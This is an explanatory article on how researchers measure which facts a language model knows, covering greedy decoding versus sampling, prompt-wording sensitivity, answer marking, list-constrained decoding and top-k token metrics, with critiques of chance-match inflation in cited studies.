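# Measuring what facts a language model knows: one query or many decoding paths

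## What it means for a language model to know a fact

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. It is trained to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Through this training, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) come to store many facts about the world. Researchers call these facts parametric knowledge, as opposed to facts that the model reads in its prompt or looks up. They measure parametric knowledge with closed-book questions, which the model must answer without documents or search, and compare each answer with the gold answer, the one that the dataset records as correct.

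What a language model knows is usually measured with a single-query test, which gives the model one prompt per fact and marks its one answer right or wrong. But a model can miss a question and then get it right on the next attempt, or when the wording changes slightly. Whether it knew the fact all along depends partly on what "know" means and partly on how a model turns probabilities into an answer. This section starts with how models produce answers, because the definitions of "know" depend on it.

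### From probabilities to an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, known as the next-token distribution. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, uses the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" should be a very likely next token. Once the software adds "Charles" to the text, the model computes a new distribution, in which "Darwin" should be the most likely token. This process repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

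The network produces only probabilities, so a separate rule, the decoding method, has to pick each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same text. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. The software divides the scores by a setting called temperature before applying softmax, and a lower temperature makes the most probable token more likely to be drawn. In a four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin, the leading word has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 0.95 at temperature 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Researchers like greedy decoding because it is repeatable, but Jurafsky and Martin point out that practical systems mostly sample, since greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. A greedy test score therefore measures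 the model under a setting that many users never encounter.

A decoding path is one complete sequence of tokens that the model could generate in reply to a prompt. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$ made of $n$ tokens,

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

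If a model assigns "Charles" probability 0.8, and "Darwin" probability 0.9 after "Charles", the answer "Charles Darwin" has probability 0.72. The same answer can also take several forms, such as "NYC" and "New York City", each with its own decoding path. The chance that a sampled answer is right is the total probability of all the paths that a fair grader would accept.

### Two invented examples

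Both examples in this part are inventions, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

In the first, someone asks a model for the capital of Washington State. The model gives Seattle a probability of 0.5, Olympia (the right answer) 0.3, and other cities 0.2 between them. Suppose that each name is a single token. Greedy decoding returns Seattle however often one repeats the question, and a single-query test records a miss. Now draw ten answers at temperature 1. Each draw misses Olympia with probability 0.7, so the chance that at least one of the ten is right is

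$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97.$$

The score rose from 0 to 0.97 even though the weights and the question stayed the same. It also depends on the temperature. At 0.1, Olympia's probability falls to about 0.006, and ten samples include it only about 6% of the time. Sampling also doesn't identify which answer is correct. At temperature 1, the ten samples contain, on average, five Seattles and three Olympias, so someone who chose the most frequent answer would still be wrong more often than not.

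The second example keeps the question and changes the numbers. The most probable first token is "S", at 0.40, and it is equally likely to continue into Seattle or Spokane. "Olympia" is a single token with a probability of 0.35, and other cities share the remaining 0.25. Greedy decoding chooses "S", so it can only produce Seattle or Spokane, each with a probability of 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20. It therefore misses Olympia, the most probable complete answer at 0.35.

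These failures differ in whether a better search would fix them. In the first example, even a perfect search for the most probable path would still return Seattle. In the second, the model's probabilities already favour the right answer but the decoding rule misses it, so a better search would correct the error. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of decoding methods, states formally that greedy decoding only approximates the most probable sequence.

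In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on hard questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. Greedy decoding got 21.2% right on average, while choosing the most probable of 1,000 sampled answers got 22.3%. Greedy decoding therefore loses some accuracy, but only a little for short answers like these.

The first token has a larger influence than that gap suggests. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the gold answer and let each model complete the answer with greedy decoding. On English questions with answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token made accuracy worse. The models may have known the corrected answers and started badly, but the start of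 a name also narrows the possible answers, as "S" does above. Sok and colleagues themselves warn that a correction of this kind does not show that the model encodes the fact.

### Three things a test can measure

A test can measure a model's answer to one question, the answers that further questioning can bring out, or the information encoded in the model's weights. People use "knows" for all three, which causes much of the confusion in this field.

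A single-query test can miss knowledge that a different prompt would bring out, as an early study showed. In *How to Query Language Models?*, Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021) gave BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, the sentence "Rodmarton is a" followed by a blank. Rodmarton is an English village, but the model's top suggestions were "farmer" (3.9%) and "businessman" (2.5%). When they put one unrelated example about an airport in front, the top suggestions became "town" (16.9%) and "village" (14.7%). When the example instead stated that Nantmor is a village, "village" rose to 75.5%.

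Adolphs and colleagues treat the score from a single prompt as a lower bound on what a model knows, and the airport result supports this view. The 75.5% result is weaker evidence, because the added example contains the answer. Even the airport result leaves some doubt, since a model whose training data never mentioned Rodmarton might still infer from the form of the name that it is a place.

One way to measure what a model's weights encode is to use a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, instead use only the model's output. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it in a passage like those in its training data.

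It is not settled whether "can be brought out" and "encoded" mean different things. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) treats them as the same. Its outward boundary contains the facts that a model gets right under every wording tested, and its parametric boundary contains the facts that at least one possible wording would bring out. A fact that passes under some wordings and fails under others is "prompt-sensitive". On this view, a fact is in the weights if and only if some prompt can bring it out. *Inside-Out* keeps the two separate because its probe sometimes ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate when 1,000 samples had not produced a correct answer once. This result does not refute the survey's definition, since some untried wording might have worked, but it does show that a tester who can try only a finite number of prompts and samples can miss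 an answer that some prompt would bring out.

### Why no definition has won

The choice of definition can more than double a score. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, questioned Google's PaLM 2-S, now an old model, using ten different prompts per question. For each prompt they took one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5. The questions fell into four groups:

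| Result across the ten prompts | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Greedy answer always right | 24% |
| Greedy answer sometimes right | 23% |
| Greedy answer never right, but at least one sample right | 17% |
| No answer right | 36% |

One can therefore report that PaLM 2-S knew 24% of these facts, or 47%, or 64%, and defend each figure.

The highest figure can count lucky guesses as knowledge. One question in the third group asks what kind of work Scott McGrew does. The gold answer is "journalist", but the model also answered film director, actor and musician, so it seems to have been guessing professions. If a model with no information about McGrew answered "journalist" 2% of the time, the probability of getting that answer at least once in 160 samples would be about 0.96.

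Philosophers have argued for a long time about what separates knowing from being right, and Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, tried to apply their answers to language models. They took five definitions from the literature. On one, knowledge is a true belief that coheres with everything else the subject believes. Another requires a justification, and another asks only that the belief support correct predictions about relevant matters. (The remaining two treat knowledge as a basic notion that needs no analysis, and as the product of intellectual virtue.)

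Whether a model knows a fact can depend on the definition used. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs, and that platypuses do. Under the coherence definition, it does not know that platypuses are mammals, because its other answers imply the opposite. Under the justification definition, it does, because it could explain step by step why a platypus is a mammal. It also passes the prediction test, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always right.

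Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. When asked whether language models know things at present, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. Some of the disagreement is about machines, but the two groups also favoured different definitions of knowledge. 52% of the computer scientists leaned towards accepting true belief as enough for knowledge, while 49% of the philosophers leaned against it.

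Defenders of the true-belief and justification accounts agree that a lucky guess is not knowledge. On the true-belief account, this is because a guess is not a belief, and on the justification account, because it has no justification. A method that counts any correct answer among many samples cannot by itself distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge.

### Who needs which sense

Someone who relies on a model's answers usually sees only one of them. In the first invented example, that person gets Olympia three times in ten. The right answer's respectable probability doesn't help them, and neither does the fact that a probe could have found it. They need to get the right answer reliably, preferably however they word the question, so a single-query test repeated over several wordings is close to what they want. A test that gives credit for one success in a hundred would badly mislead them.

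A wrong answer to one question is poor evidence that a model lacks a fact. On the survey's definition of the parametric boundary, absence is impossible to prove, because there is always another wording to try. This matters in unlearning, where developers try to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous information from a trained model. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested models after unlearning. With a common method called NPO, a single sampled answer revealed the supposedly removed fact on 20.6% of questions. With 128 samples per question, at least one answer revealed it on 74.5%.

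The treated model retains far less than its score of 74.5% at 128 samples suggests. Reisizadeh and colleagues ran the same test on a model retrained without the facts in question, and its score also rose, from 16.9% at one sample to 62.2% at 128. Most of the rise therefore doesn't depend on having seen the material, and presumably comes from guessing and lenient marking. But the gap between the two models grows from about 4 percentage points at one sample to about 12 at 128, so the treated model does retain something that one sample barely shows.

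According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI requires its signatories to evaluate models with at least state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning methods that draw out what a model can do. The stated aim is to minimise under-elicitation, so a greedy answer to one prompt is not enough for an assessor under that rule.

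### The order of work

Both kinds of user can follow the same steps and stop at different points. The first step is to ask the model the question once, mark the answer, and check how much the result depends on wording and marking. The second is to search for more answers by reading the model's top-ranked tokens, drawing many samples, steering it away from answers it has already given, or letting it reason first. Searching produces many candidates, most of them wrong, so a user without a gold answer must then choose among them. The next step is to control for guessing by estimating how many of the recovered answers would have turned up even if the model didn't know the fact. It makes sense to compare methods only after this control, using the same questions and the same number of attempts.

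## Asking once: how wording and marking change the score

A single-query test starts with a knowledge base, which stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). The tester writes one template for each relation, such as "[subject] was born in ___", then fills in each subject and takes the model's greedy answer. The score is the share of answers that match the triple's object, which is the gold answer.

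Each step involves choices that have nothing to do with the model's weights. The template may be a question or a sentence with a gap. The prompt may include solved examples or let the model answer "unsure" (the next section covers the effect of that option). The marking may require one exact string or accept other ways of writing the answer.

Some relations suit this kind of test better than others. For *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues sorted 24 relations by whether the answer is hard to guess and whether it has one clear level of detail. Only five (spouse, child, author, manufacturer and record label) met both criteria. Capitals failed because only about 200 exist, which makes guessing easier. Birthplaces are hard to guess, but a city, a state and a country can all be right, so the tester has to decide beforehand which answers count as correct.

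### The fill-in-the-blank test and its lower bound

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, the standard early test, which was built for fill-in-the-blank models such as BERT. Its main part covers 41 relations from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, with up to 1,000 facts and one handwritten sentence for each relation. Every correct answer is a single token, and the model's answer is the word it ranks highest for the gap, out of about 21,000.

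BERT-large, the bigger of the two BERT models, got 32.3% right, while a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation got 22.0%. The gap was large for relations that pair each subject with its own object, such as capitals (74.5% against 1.8%), but small for relations where subjects and objects can both have several partners (24.3% against 22.0%).

Petroni and colleagues knew that other templates worked better for some relations, and argued that their score was therefore a lower bound on what the model knows. They compared this to querying a database that stores "works-for": a user who asks for "is-working-for" gets nothing back, even though the database contains the fact. But the argument accounts only for errors that lower the score. A model can also get credit for facts it may never have stored, by giving the most common answer or inferring a birthplace from an Italian-sounding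 name. So 32.3% is a lower bound on what BERT-large could answer with better wording, but not strictly on what it knows.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tried to raise the bound by collecting more wordings. They took phrases from Wikipedia sentences that mention both subject and object, and translated existing prompts into German and back. Each method produced 40 prompts per relation, which they ranked and weighted on a separate set of facts. The table shows the best results for BERT-base, the smaller model. Its last column gives every distinct answer equal weight because some answers dominate their relation. For example, more than half of the gold answers for native language are French.

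| Way of asking BERT-base | Accuracy, every fact equal | Accuracy, every distinct answer equal |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, no model | 22.0% | 2.2% |
| One handwritten prompt | 31.1% | 22.8% |
| Best single prompt | 34.1% | 22.8% |
| Weighted combination of prompts | 39.6% | 26.6% |
| At least one prompt right | 52.6% | 38.0% |

The best single prompt adds three points on one measure and nothing on the other, so its gain probably comes from common answers. Combining prompts improves both measures. Nobody could obtain the bottom row's scores in practice, because picking the prompt that worked requires the gold answer. With dozens of prompts, some of the hits will also be luck.

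Small changes in wording had large effects. Replacing "plays in ___ position" with "plays at ___ position" raised accuracy on that relation by 23 points. The biggest gain, 60 points, came from replacing "is affiliated with the ___ religion" with "who converted to ___". Adolphs and colleagues later found that this was because the gold answers are nouns such as "Christianity", while the original sentence calls for "Christian". BERT's grammatical answers had been marked wrong, a fault of the marking as much as of the wording.

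Adolphs and colleagues also tested solved examples beyond the Rodmarton case. Ten examples raised BERT-large's score on LAMA's main part to 44.8%, slightly above the best weighted combination of prompts (43.9%). Scores rose most for ambiguous relations such as "is located in" and least for clear ones such as "is the capital of". On a smaller set about people's births and deaths, ten examples lowered the score from 10.5% to 7.0%. The researchers suspect that BERT had been guessing places from people's names and that the examples interfered with this.

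A model can score higher when the query is a sentence from real text instead of a template. In *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024) gave BERT-large the Wikipedia sentences from which LAMA's facts come, with the answer blanked out. Its accuracy was 72%, against 30% with templates. But BERT was trained on Wikipedia, so it may have been completing a sentence from its training data, and such sentences often contain extra clues. The models' ranking also changed. RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, ranked 7th of 16 with natural sentences and 12th with templates.

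### Hundreds of wordings for each fact

Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, extended this work to newer models and far more prompts. They wrote five templates for each of LAMA's 41 relations, used GPT-4 to paraphrase each template 19 times, and checked the results by hand. They also added alternative names for the subjects, which brought their dataset, MyriadLAMA, to about 6.5 million prompts for 24,643 subject-relation pairs, or about 263 per pair. The dataset also accepts several ways of writing the answer.

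The BELIEF test draws a random set of wordings, scores the model on them, and repeats this 50,000 times to get an average accuracy and a spread. It measures consistency as the share of pairs of prompts about the same fact that produce the same answer. It measures reliability by subtracting accuracy from the model's confidence. For models that generate text, confidence is the share of 100 sampled answers that match the greedy one.

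Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, averaged 33.9% when the prompt contained only an instruction, with 26 points between its best and worst draws. Adding four solved examples in the same template as the question raised the average to 66.2% and cut the spread to under 3 points. Some of that gain has little to do with memory, because the examples also raised the share of responses in the one-word form the test asks for from less than half to 93%.

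For Llama-3-8B, Zhao and colleagues also worked out what a tester could reach by choosing the wording with hindsight:

| Llama-3-8B on MyriadLAMA | No examples | Four examples in the same template |
|---|---|---|
| Average over wordings | 34.3% | 72.7% |
| Best wording for each relation | 71.0% | 77.3% |
| At least one wording right | 87.6% | 86.3% |

The examples more than double the average and leave the bottom row almost unchanged, so they may make facts easier to reach without bringing out any new ones. Zhao and colleagues treat the bottom row as an approximate upper limit on what the model has memorised. But with about 263 wordings per fact, lucky guesses can inflate that figure, as they could in the Scott McGrew example, so 87.6% can't be taken as a measure of knowledge without a control. Lucky guesses can also inflate scores for prompts that researchers train to produce gold answers.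 The section on lucky guesses compares those prompts with random controls.

The consistency scores can also count two correct answers as a disagreement. Llama-3-70B, tested with five templates and four examples, got 82% right with a spread of only 1.4 points, yet its consistency was 46%. If 82% of answers are right under each wording, two wordings must both be right on at least 64% of facts. So on roughly 18% of facts or more, both answers were correct but different. This is probably because MyriadLAMA allows several right answers per fact, such as "guitar" and "piano" for an instrument that John Lennon played.

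Llama-2-7B was underconfident by 9 points when given examples. Meta's instruction-tuned version was overconfident by 21 points and less accurate (59.0% against 66.2%).

More recent evidence suggests that disagreement between wordings can be useful. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) uses BEAR, a test of 7,731 facts in 60 relations that supplies a fixed list of candidate answers. The software inserts each candidate into the template ("Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", "Balach Marri died in Iran") and computes the probability of the whole sentence. The candidate in the most probable sentence counts as the model's answer, so the model doesn't have to generate anything. Rescaling these probabilities to sum to 1 over the candidates gives a confidence for each answer.

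Kissling and colleagues used five wordings per relation and checked whether confidence matched accuracy. With one wording, the average gap between the two was 11.4 points for Qwen3.5-9B, a recent open model. Averaging the confidence over all five wordings, counting zero for any wording that produced a different answer, reduced the gap to 3.4 points. For Gemma-3-12B, the gap fell from 19.3 to 5.3 points. Counting how many wordings agreed worked less well.

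These figures depend on having a list of candidates, and Kissling and colleagues doubt they would carry over directly to open questions. Even in this controlled setting, the models were sensitive to wording. Putting "I'm 25% confident that" before the statement cut Gemma-7B's accuracy by 15 points.

### When the marking causes the wording effect

The religion example suggests that rigid marking may cause much of the reported sensitivity to wording. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this with 12 prompt templates, seven models and six benchmarks. When the software picked the option with the highest likelihood, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on a multiple-choice science test ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when the model wrote out its answer and a second language model marked it.

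That comparison changes both how the software reads the answer and how it marks it, so we can't attribute the whole difference to marking. The result closest to a closed-book test comes from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Human markers checked GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 of these questions under all 12 templates, and they gave the same verdict every time for 88% of the questions.

This stability is only partly reassuring, because a question that the model always gets wrong also counts as stable. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and the answer format but left the question itself alone, whereas MyriadLAMA rewrites the statement of the fact. Both findings can be true, because a modern chat model may handle different instructions well and still respond differently when someone rephrases the relation.

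*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded only the wrong options in an easy science test, and accuracy fell by about 12 to 13% in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Frontier models were also sensitive to phrasing.

### Restricting the answer to a list of names

One way to remove disputes over surface forms is to stop the model from producing any form but the expected one. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, do this without changing the model's weights. Their method works as follows:

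1. For the relation in the question, the software looks up every object that the knowledge base YAGO records. If the question asks which teams Lionel Messi has played for, it retrieves all the teams in YAGO that anyone has played for. Each has a single fixed name, taken from its Wikipedia title.
2. It arranges the tokens of these names in a tree, so that names with the same beginning share a branch.
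3. The model receives the question and begins to answer, but at each step it can only produce a token that continues a branch. If the only names on the list that begin with "Paris" are "Paris Saint-Germain FC" and "Paris FC", it must continue with one of those two.
4. At the end of a name, the model either stops or produces a separator and starts another name.
5. The software splits the output at the separators and compares the names with the gold answers.

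Since a question can have several right answers, the score is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's answers that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of the gold answers that the model gives):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

El Hamdani and colleagues tested the method on YAGO-QA, their set of 19,137 questions about 50 relations. The restriction raised Llama-3.1-70B's precision from 32.7 to 50.0 and its recall from 31.9 to 42.6, which brought F1 from 32.3 to 46.0. The 8B model reached an F1 of 33.0 with the restriction, slightly above the 70B model's 32.3 without it.

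One question asks what the Washington Square Arch in New York is made from, and the gold answer is "Tuckahoe marble". Answering freely, the model wrote that the arch is made from marble, which exact matching marked wrong. When restricted to a list of answers, it produced "Tuckahoe marble". The model chose the more specific name by itself only if plain "marble" was also on the list. Otherwise, the list ruled out the vaguer answer, so the model needed less knowledge to answer correctly.

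### How much the list gives away

One objection to giving the model a list of permitted answers is that the list supplies information, since it always contains the gold answer and indicates what type of thing to name. Another of El Hamdani and colleagues' examples shows that the restriction can change the answer itself, not just how a name is written. Asked for the language of the television series *Choti Sarrdaarni*, the model answered "Punjabi" without the restriction and "Hindi", the gold answer, with it.

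To see how much the choice of candidates matters, El Hamdani and colleagues replaced the list for each relation with one list of 3.6 million names covering all the relations:

| F1 on YAGO-QA | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer, exact matching | 20.8 | 32.3 |
| Any of 3.6 million names | 29.1 | 35.8 |
| Only names recorded for the relation | 33.0 | 46.0 |

With the long list, the larger model keeps only 3.5 of the 13.7 points it gained. The other 10.2 depend on narrowing the candidates to the right relation, which is the help the objection describes. The objection is weaker for the smaller model, which keeps 8.3 of its 12.2 points.

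Restricting answers to the list can't produce a high score on its own. Always giving the most common answer for each relation scores 5.1, and a model with only 135 million parameters scored 2.5 under the same restriction that took Llama-3.1-70B to 46.0. But these baselines don't rule out that the list gives full credit for partial knowledge. A model that links a person to Italian football but not to the right club is much more likely to answer correctly when it can only name clubs.

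Another experiment listed the candidate answers in the prompt and let models answer freely, using relations whose lists were short enough to fit. Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.5 this way, almost the same as with restricted decoding, which allows only answers from the list. SmolLM2-1.7B, a much smaller model, scored 4.3 with the candidates in the prompt, 8.0 without them and 14.6 with restricted decoding, so it evidently couldn't use a long list.

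The objection is therefore partly right. Exact matching of free answers does understate what these models know, but the score of 46.0 measures how well Llama-3.1-70B picks from a list, which is easier than recalling an answer without one. It would be most useful to know how the free answers score under lenient marking, because that would separate correct answers in the wrong form from answers the model got right only when it saw the list. Results for relations with few possible values deserve particular suspicion. On KAMEL, a second dataset, Llama-3.1-70B went from 0 to 45.3 on singers' voice types, but there are only a handful of common voice types.

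### Exact matching and model judges

Exact matching marks an answer right only if it is the same string as the gold answer, usually after software removes differences such as capital letters. It takes little effort and is repeatable, but it fails on ordinary variation. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) gives the example of a model that wrote "September 8, 2010" when the gold answer was "8 September 2010". *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) reports, from marking answers by hand, that most failures of exact matching were variations in form like this one. A looser rule accepts any reply that contains the gold answer, but it would also accept "not Paris" for "Paris".

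The main alternative is a model judge, a second language model that receives the question, the gold answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply means the same as the gold answer. Recent comparisons with human markers clearly favour it. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of questions whose answers are lists, the judge agreed with people on 92.8% of 3,313 list items and gave slightly lower scores than they did. In *VākQA* (2026), which tests spoken questions in Telugu, the correlation with human marks was 0.81 for a good judge and 0.37 for exact matching. That study also found that judging in a language with little training data requires a sufficiently capable model.

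Testers can combine the two methods by accepting exact matches and sending only the remaining answers to a judge. This makes sense because *CLEV* (2025) found that exact matching is harsh, but that the matches it does find agree closely with human judgement. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) compared this shortcut with judging every answer and found similar results on questions that come with a passage to read.

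A judge needs an explicit rule for how much detail a correct answer must include. If the reference answer is "Tuckahoe marble", then "marble" is true but incomplete, and two judges with different instructions could mark it differently without either making a mistake. The judge's marks also need to be checked against human marks on a sample of the actual questions, especially if the tester plans to draw many answers to each one. A judge that accepts 1% of wrong answers hardly affects a single-query score, but given 100 wrong answers to the same question, it would accept at least one with probability $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$ if its errors were independent.

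### When one query is enough

One query per fact is enough to estimate how often a model answers correctly in normal use, or to compare two models if the difference between them is larger than the difference between wordings. This is easy to check by running about a thousand of the questions under five wordings and comparing the scores. If the scores stay within a point or two of each other, one wording is enough for the full set.

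If the scores differ by 20 points between wordings, a ranking based on one wording may be due to the template. Solved examples in the same template as the question often shrink the spread, though they also show the model what type of answer to guess. Otherwise, the tester should report the average and range over several wordings.

The overall score can stay nearly the same across wordings even when the model gets some facts right under one wording and wrong under another. Anyone testing for particular facts, as in unlearning, should therefore ask about each one in several ways.

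## Looking for the right answer among the top-ranked tokens

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but a single query shows only the answer that the decoding rule picks. If the right answer ranks second or third, a tester with access to the probabilities can find it without querying the model again. Open models provide these probabilities in full, while commercial services usually restrict them.

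Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgable?*, turned the idea into a metric called Hits@k. For each question, they rank the possible next tokens at the point where the answer begins and check whether any of the top $k$ matches the gold answer. With $N$ questions, of which $N^k_{\text{correct}}$ have a match,

$$\text{Hits@}k = \frac{N^k_{\text{correct}}}{N}.$$

In one example, Llama-3-8B responded "unsure" even though a token from the correct answer ranked second. This counts as a miss in a single-query test but as a hit under Hits@2.

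### What the metric finds

The questions come from *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 18,000 question-answer pairs. It divides facts into head, torso and tail, from the most popular subjects to the least. Sun's team tested 16 models and found them weakest on the torso and tail. Tao and colleagues used the questions on general knowledge (from DBpedia), films (IMDb) and books (Goodreads), and counted the most frequent 10% of subjects as the head.

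Their 2024 version covers eight open models, and their ICLR conference version (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers nine. The table shows five of them. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly with greedy decoding.

| Model | Accuracy, DBpedia head | Hits@100, DBpedia head | Hits@100, DBpedia tail | Hits@100, IMDb head | Hits@100, Goodreads head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
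| Llama-2-70B | 16.0% | 70.5% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.8% | 90.5% | 87.1% | 69.7% | 67.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 11.2% | 92.1% | 87.9% | 56.9% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.2% | 75.3% | 70.8% | 53.9% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | 17.3% | 90.1% | 86.8% | 55.7% | 43.8% |

The figures for smaller $k$ are less clear. Tao and colleagues report in their text that Llama-3-8B scores 57.9% on DBpedia at $k = 5$, but an appendix table lists 48.3% for the head, 42.4% for the torso and 36.9% for the tail. All three are below 57.9%, so no average of them can equal it, and at least one set of figures must be wrong or come from a different setup.

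Tao and colleagues interpret the hits as knowledge that the model stores but fails to express, and they give three reasons. First, Llama-3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the top 100 are less than 0.1% of it, and a match in such a small group seems unlikely to be an accident. Second, the score rises steeply between $k = 1$ and $k = 5$, which suggests that the right answer often ranks just below the top. Third, a method that skips uninformative tokens recovers some correct answers.

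### How many hits are accidents?

Tao and colleagues count a token as a match if it shares at least three consecutive characters with the gold answer, so the argument from vocabulary size, which requires one particular token to turn up, doesn't work. For the gold answer "Netherlands", the tokens "the", "her" and "and" all qualify. For "Saint Petersburg", the wrong answer "Hamburg" qualifies because it also contains "burg". A token "198" matches every year of the 1980s, while a model that splits numbers into single digits can never match a year. There is a good reason for the rule, since models often break names into pieces, but it also accepts many pieces of other words.

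The paper gives no baseline for chance matches, so it doesn't show how often a wrong answer would score a hit. Suppose each token matches by accident with probability 0.01, independently of the others. As with the lenient judge in the previous section, the chance of at least one match in 100 tokens is then about 0.63. With a probability of 0.02 it is 0.87, which happens to be Llama-3-8B's score on the DBpedia tail. Real tokens are not independent, because several of the top 100 are often variants of one name (the section on questions with many right answers returns to this).

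One can push the illustration further with the appendix figures. Suppose that every hit in Llama-3-8B's top five is real, and that each of the other 95 tokens matches by accident with probability 0.017. For the tail, the expected score at $k = 100$ is

$$0.369 + 0.631 \times (1 - 0.983^{95}) \approx 0.88.$$

The same rate of accidental matches gives 90% for the head and 89% for the torso. The reported scores are 90.5%, 88.1% and 87.1%, so accidental matches at a single low rate could account for nearly all of the rise from $k = 5$ to $k = 100$. The fit is worse at $k = 50$, where the calculation predicts 71% to 76% but Tao and colleagues report more than 80%. To explain this difference, accidental matches would have to be more common near the top of the ranking, which is plausible because the tokens there tend to begin names of the right type.

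Chance hits would also explain why popularity matters so little at $k = 100$. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on DBpedia falls by almost half from head to tail (9.8% to 5.1%), and its Hits@5 falls by about a quarter in the appendix figures, but its Hits@100 falls only from 90.5% to 87.1%. Tao and colleagues conclude that models retain a lot about obscure subjects but often fail to output it. However, if chance pushes every group's score towards 100%, the differences between groups will be small regardless of how much the model has retained.

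Differences in Hits@100 between models are even harder to explain as differences in knowledge. Qwen2-1.5B answers 1.2% of the DBpedia head questions correctly and Llama-2-70B answers 16.0%, yet the smaller model has the higher Hits@100 on all three head sets. On Goodreads, Llama-3-8B beats Llama-3-70B by more than 23 points. Tao and colleagues infer that larger models don't necessarily have richer memories, and they credit Llama 3's lead over Llama 2 to newer training data. Another possible explanation for that lead is that Llama 3's vocabulary is four times the size of Llama 2's and has more long tokens, which can share three characters with an answer. Vocabulary can't explain the gap between the two Llama 3 models, which use the same one, and I know of no good explanation for that gap.

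Even at $k = 1$, the matching rule inflates the score. Hits@1 is computed on the token that greedy decoding picks, so it should be close to accuracy. Tao and colleagues report a Hits@1 of 17.2% for Llama-3-8B on DBpedia, but the model's accuracy is at most 9.8% in any of the three popularity groups. At least two-fifths of the top-ranked matches therefore lead to a wrong answer. The scores at $k = 5$ are too high to come only from accidental matches at a rate of 1% or 2%, so some of those hits probably reflect knowledge, but the paper provides no way to tell how many.

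### Skipping "unsure"

The prompt in these experiments lets the model answer "unsure", an option that testers include to discourage made-up answers. This option has a large effect on the score. More than half of Llama-3-8B's responses on DBpedia were uninformative ("unsure", a blank or a repeated string), and the share was higher for less popular subjects. Tao and colleagues argue in the 2026 version that the option can suppress correct answers.

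Their filter, SkipUnsure, tries to get those answers back without using the gold answer:

1. The software runs the prompt once and sorts the possible next tokens by score.
2. Starting from the top, it deletes each token that begins with "uns", is empty, has fewer than three characters or consists only of very common words such as "the".
3. It stops at the first token that survives and adds it to the end of the prompt.
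4. The model continues from there, and the software marks the completed answer.

If the top token is already informative, the filter changes nothing. It can also remove a correct token, because a short one such as "St" may be the start of the right name.

| Accuracy on DBpedia | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B with the filter | 13.6% | 10.5% | 7.6% |
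| Llama-3-70B | 11.2% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3-70B with the filter | 23.0% | 18.1% | 12.7% |

The largest gain Tao and colleagues report is 11.8 points, for Llama-3-70B on the head. On IMDb, the same model rose from 19.1% to 25.4% on the head but only from 4.3% to 4.9% on the tail, and Llama-2-70B didn't improve on the head.

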